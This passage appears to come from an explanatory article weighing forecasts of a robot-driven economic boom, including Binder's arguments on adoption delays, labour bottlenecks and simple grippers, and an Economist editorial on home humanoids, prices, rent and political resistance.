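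Binder accepts that adoption takes time but calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, especially in software, because people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

A difference of a few years matters for a forecast about 2036. If AI good enough to run such an industry arrived in 2032 and companies took three years to adopt it widely, the boom would begin in 2035. Binder himself expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time. By 2036, many new factories might be under construction, but there might not yet be many more robots.

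Binder also argues that production could grow greatly even if robots never do everything. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers replaced by robots elsewhere can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This works only if the displaced workers can learn the job. For example, millions of available warehouse workers would not end a shortage of people who can repair chip-making machines.

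His reply to doubts about robot hands is less convincing. He argues that an intelligent controller can do a lot with a simple gripper, because amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. But the wearer of a hook feels the tension in the cable that opens it, and often has a natural hand as well. The example supports the idea that robots can do much useful work with poor hands, but it doesn't show that they can do all the work in 402 industries.

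### The Economist's forecast

The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, an editorial of November 2026, takes the prospect seriously but acknowledges that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. The Spanish edition, Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), contains the full argument. The magazine expects political resistance to robots but thinks it probably won't be enough to stop them. It compares them with driverless cars, which have spread more slowly than the technology allows because local authorities and taxi drivers oppose them.

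If robots take over production, factories will have less reason to move to countries with low wages, and the prices of land and energy will matter more. Care for the elderly and other services that have always needed about the same amount of human work could become much cheaper. Goods that robots make in abundance might shrink to almost nothing in measured output because their prices fall faster than production rises, as has already happened to food. Land would stay scarce, so rent could make up most of measured output. The magazine hopes that people will still pay for human company and performance, which would give those without robots something to sell to those who own them. Otherwise the owners could become very rich while other people compete with machines for energy and land.

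The Economist expects the humanoid revolution to begin in the home, with the first million robots in American households within 5 to 15 years. That would be a poor start for exponential growth, because a robot that loads a dishwasher saves its owner time but makes no robots and earns no money to buy any. Price is another obstacle. 1X charges about $20,000 for its home robot, while surveys mentioned by DonanımHaber suggest that most Americans would not pay more than $5,000. Sales to enthusiasts could still help by giving makers of motors and gear reducers a reason to expand before factories want humanoids in large numbers.
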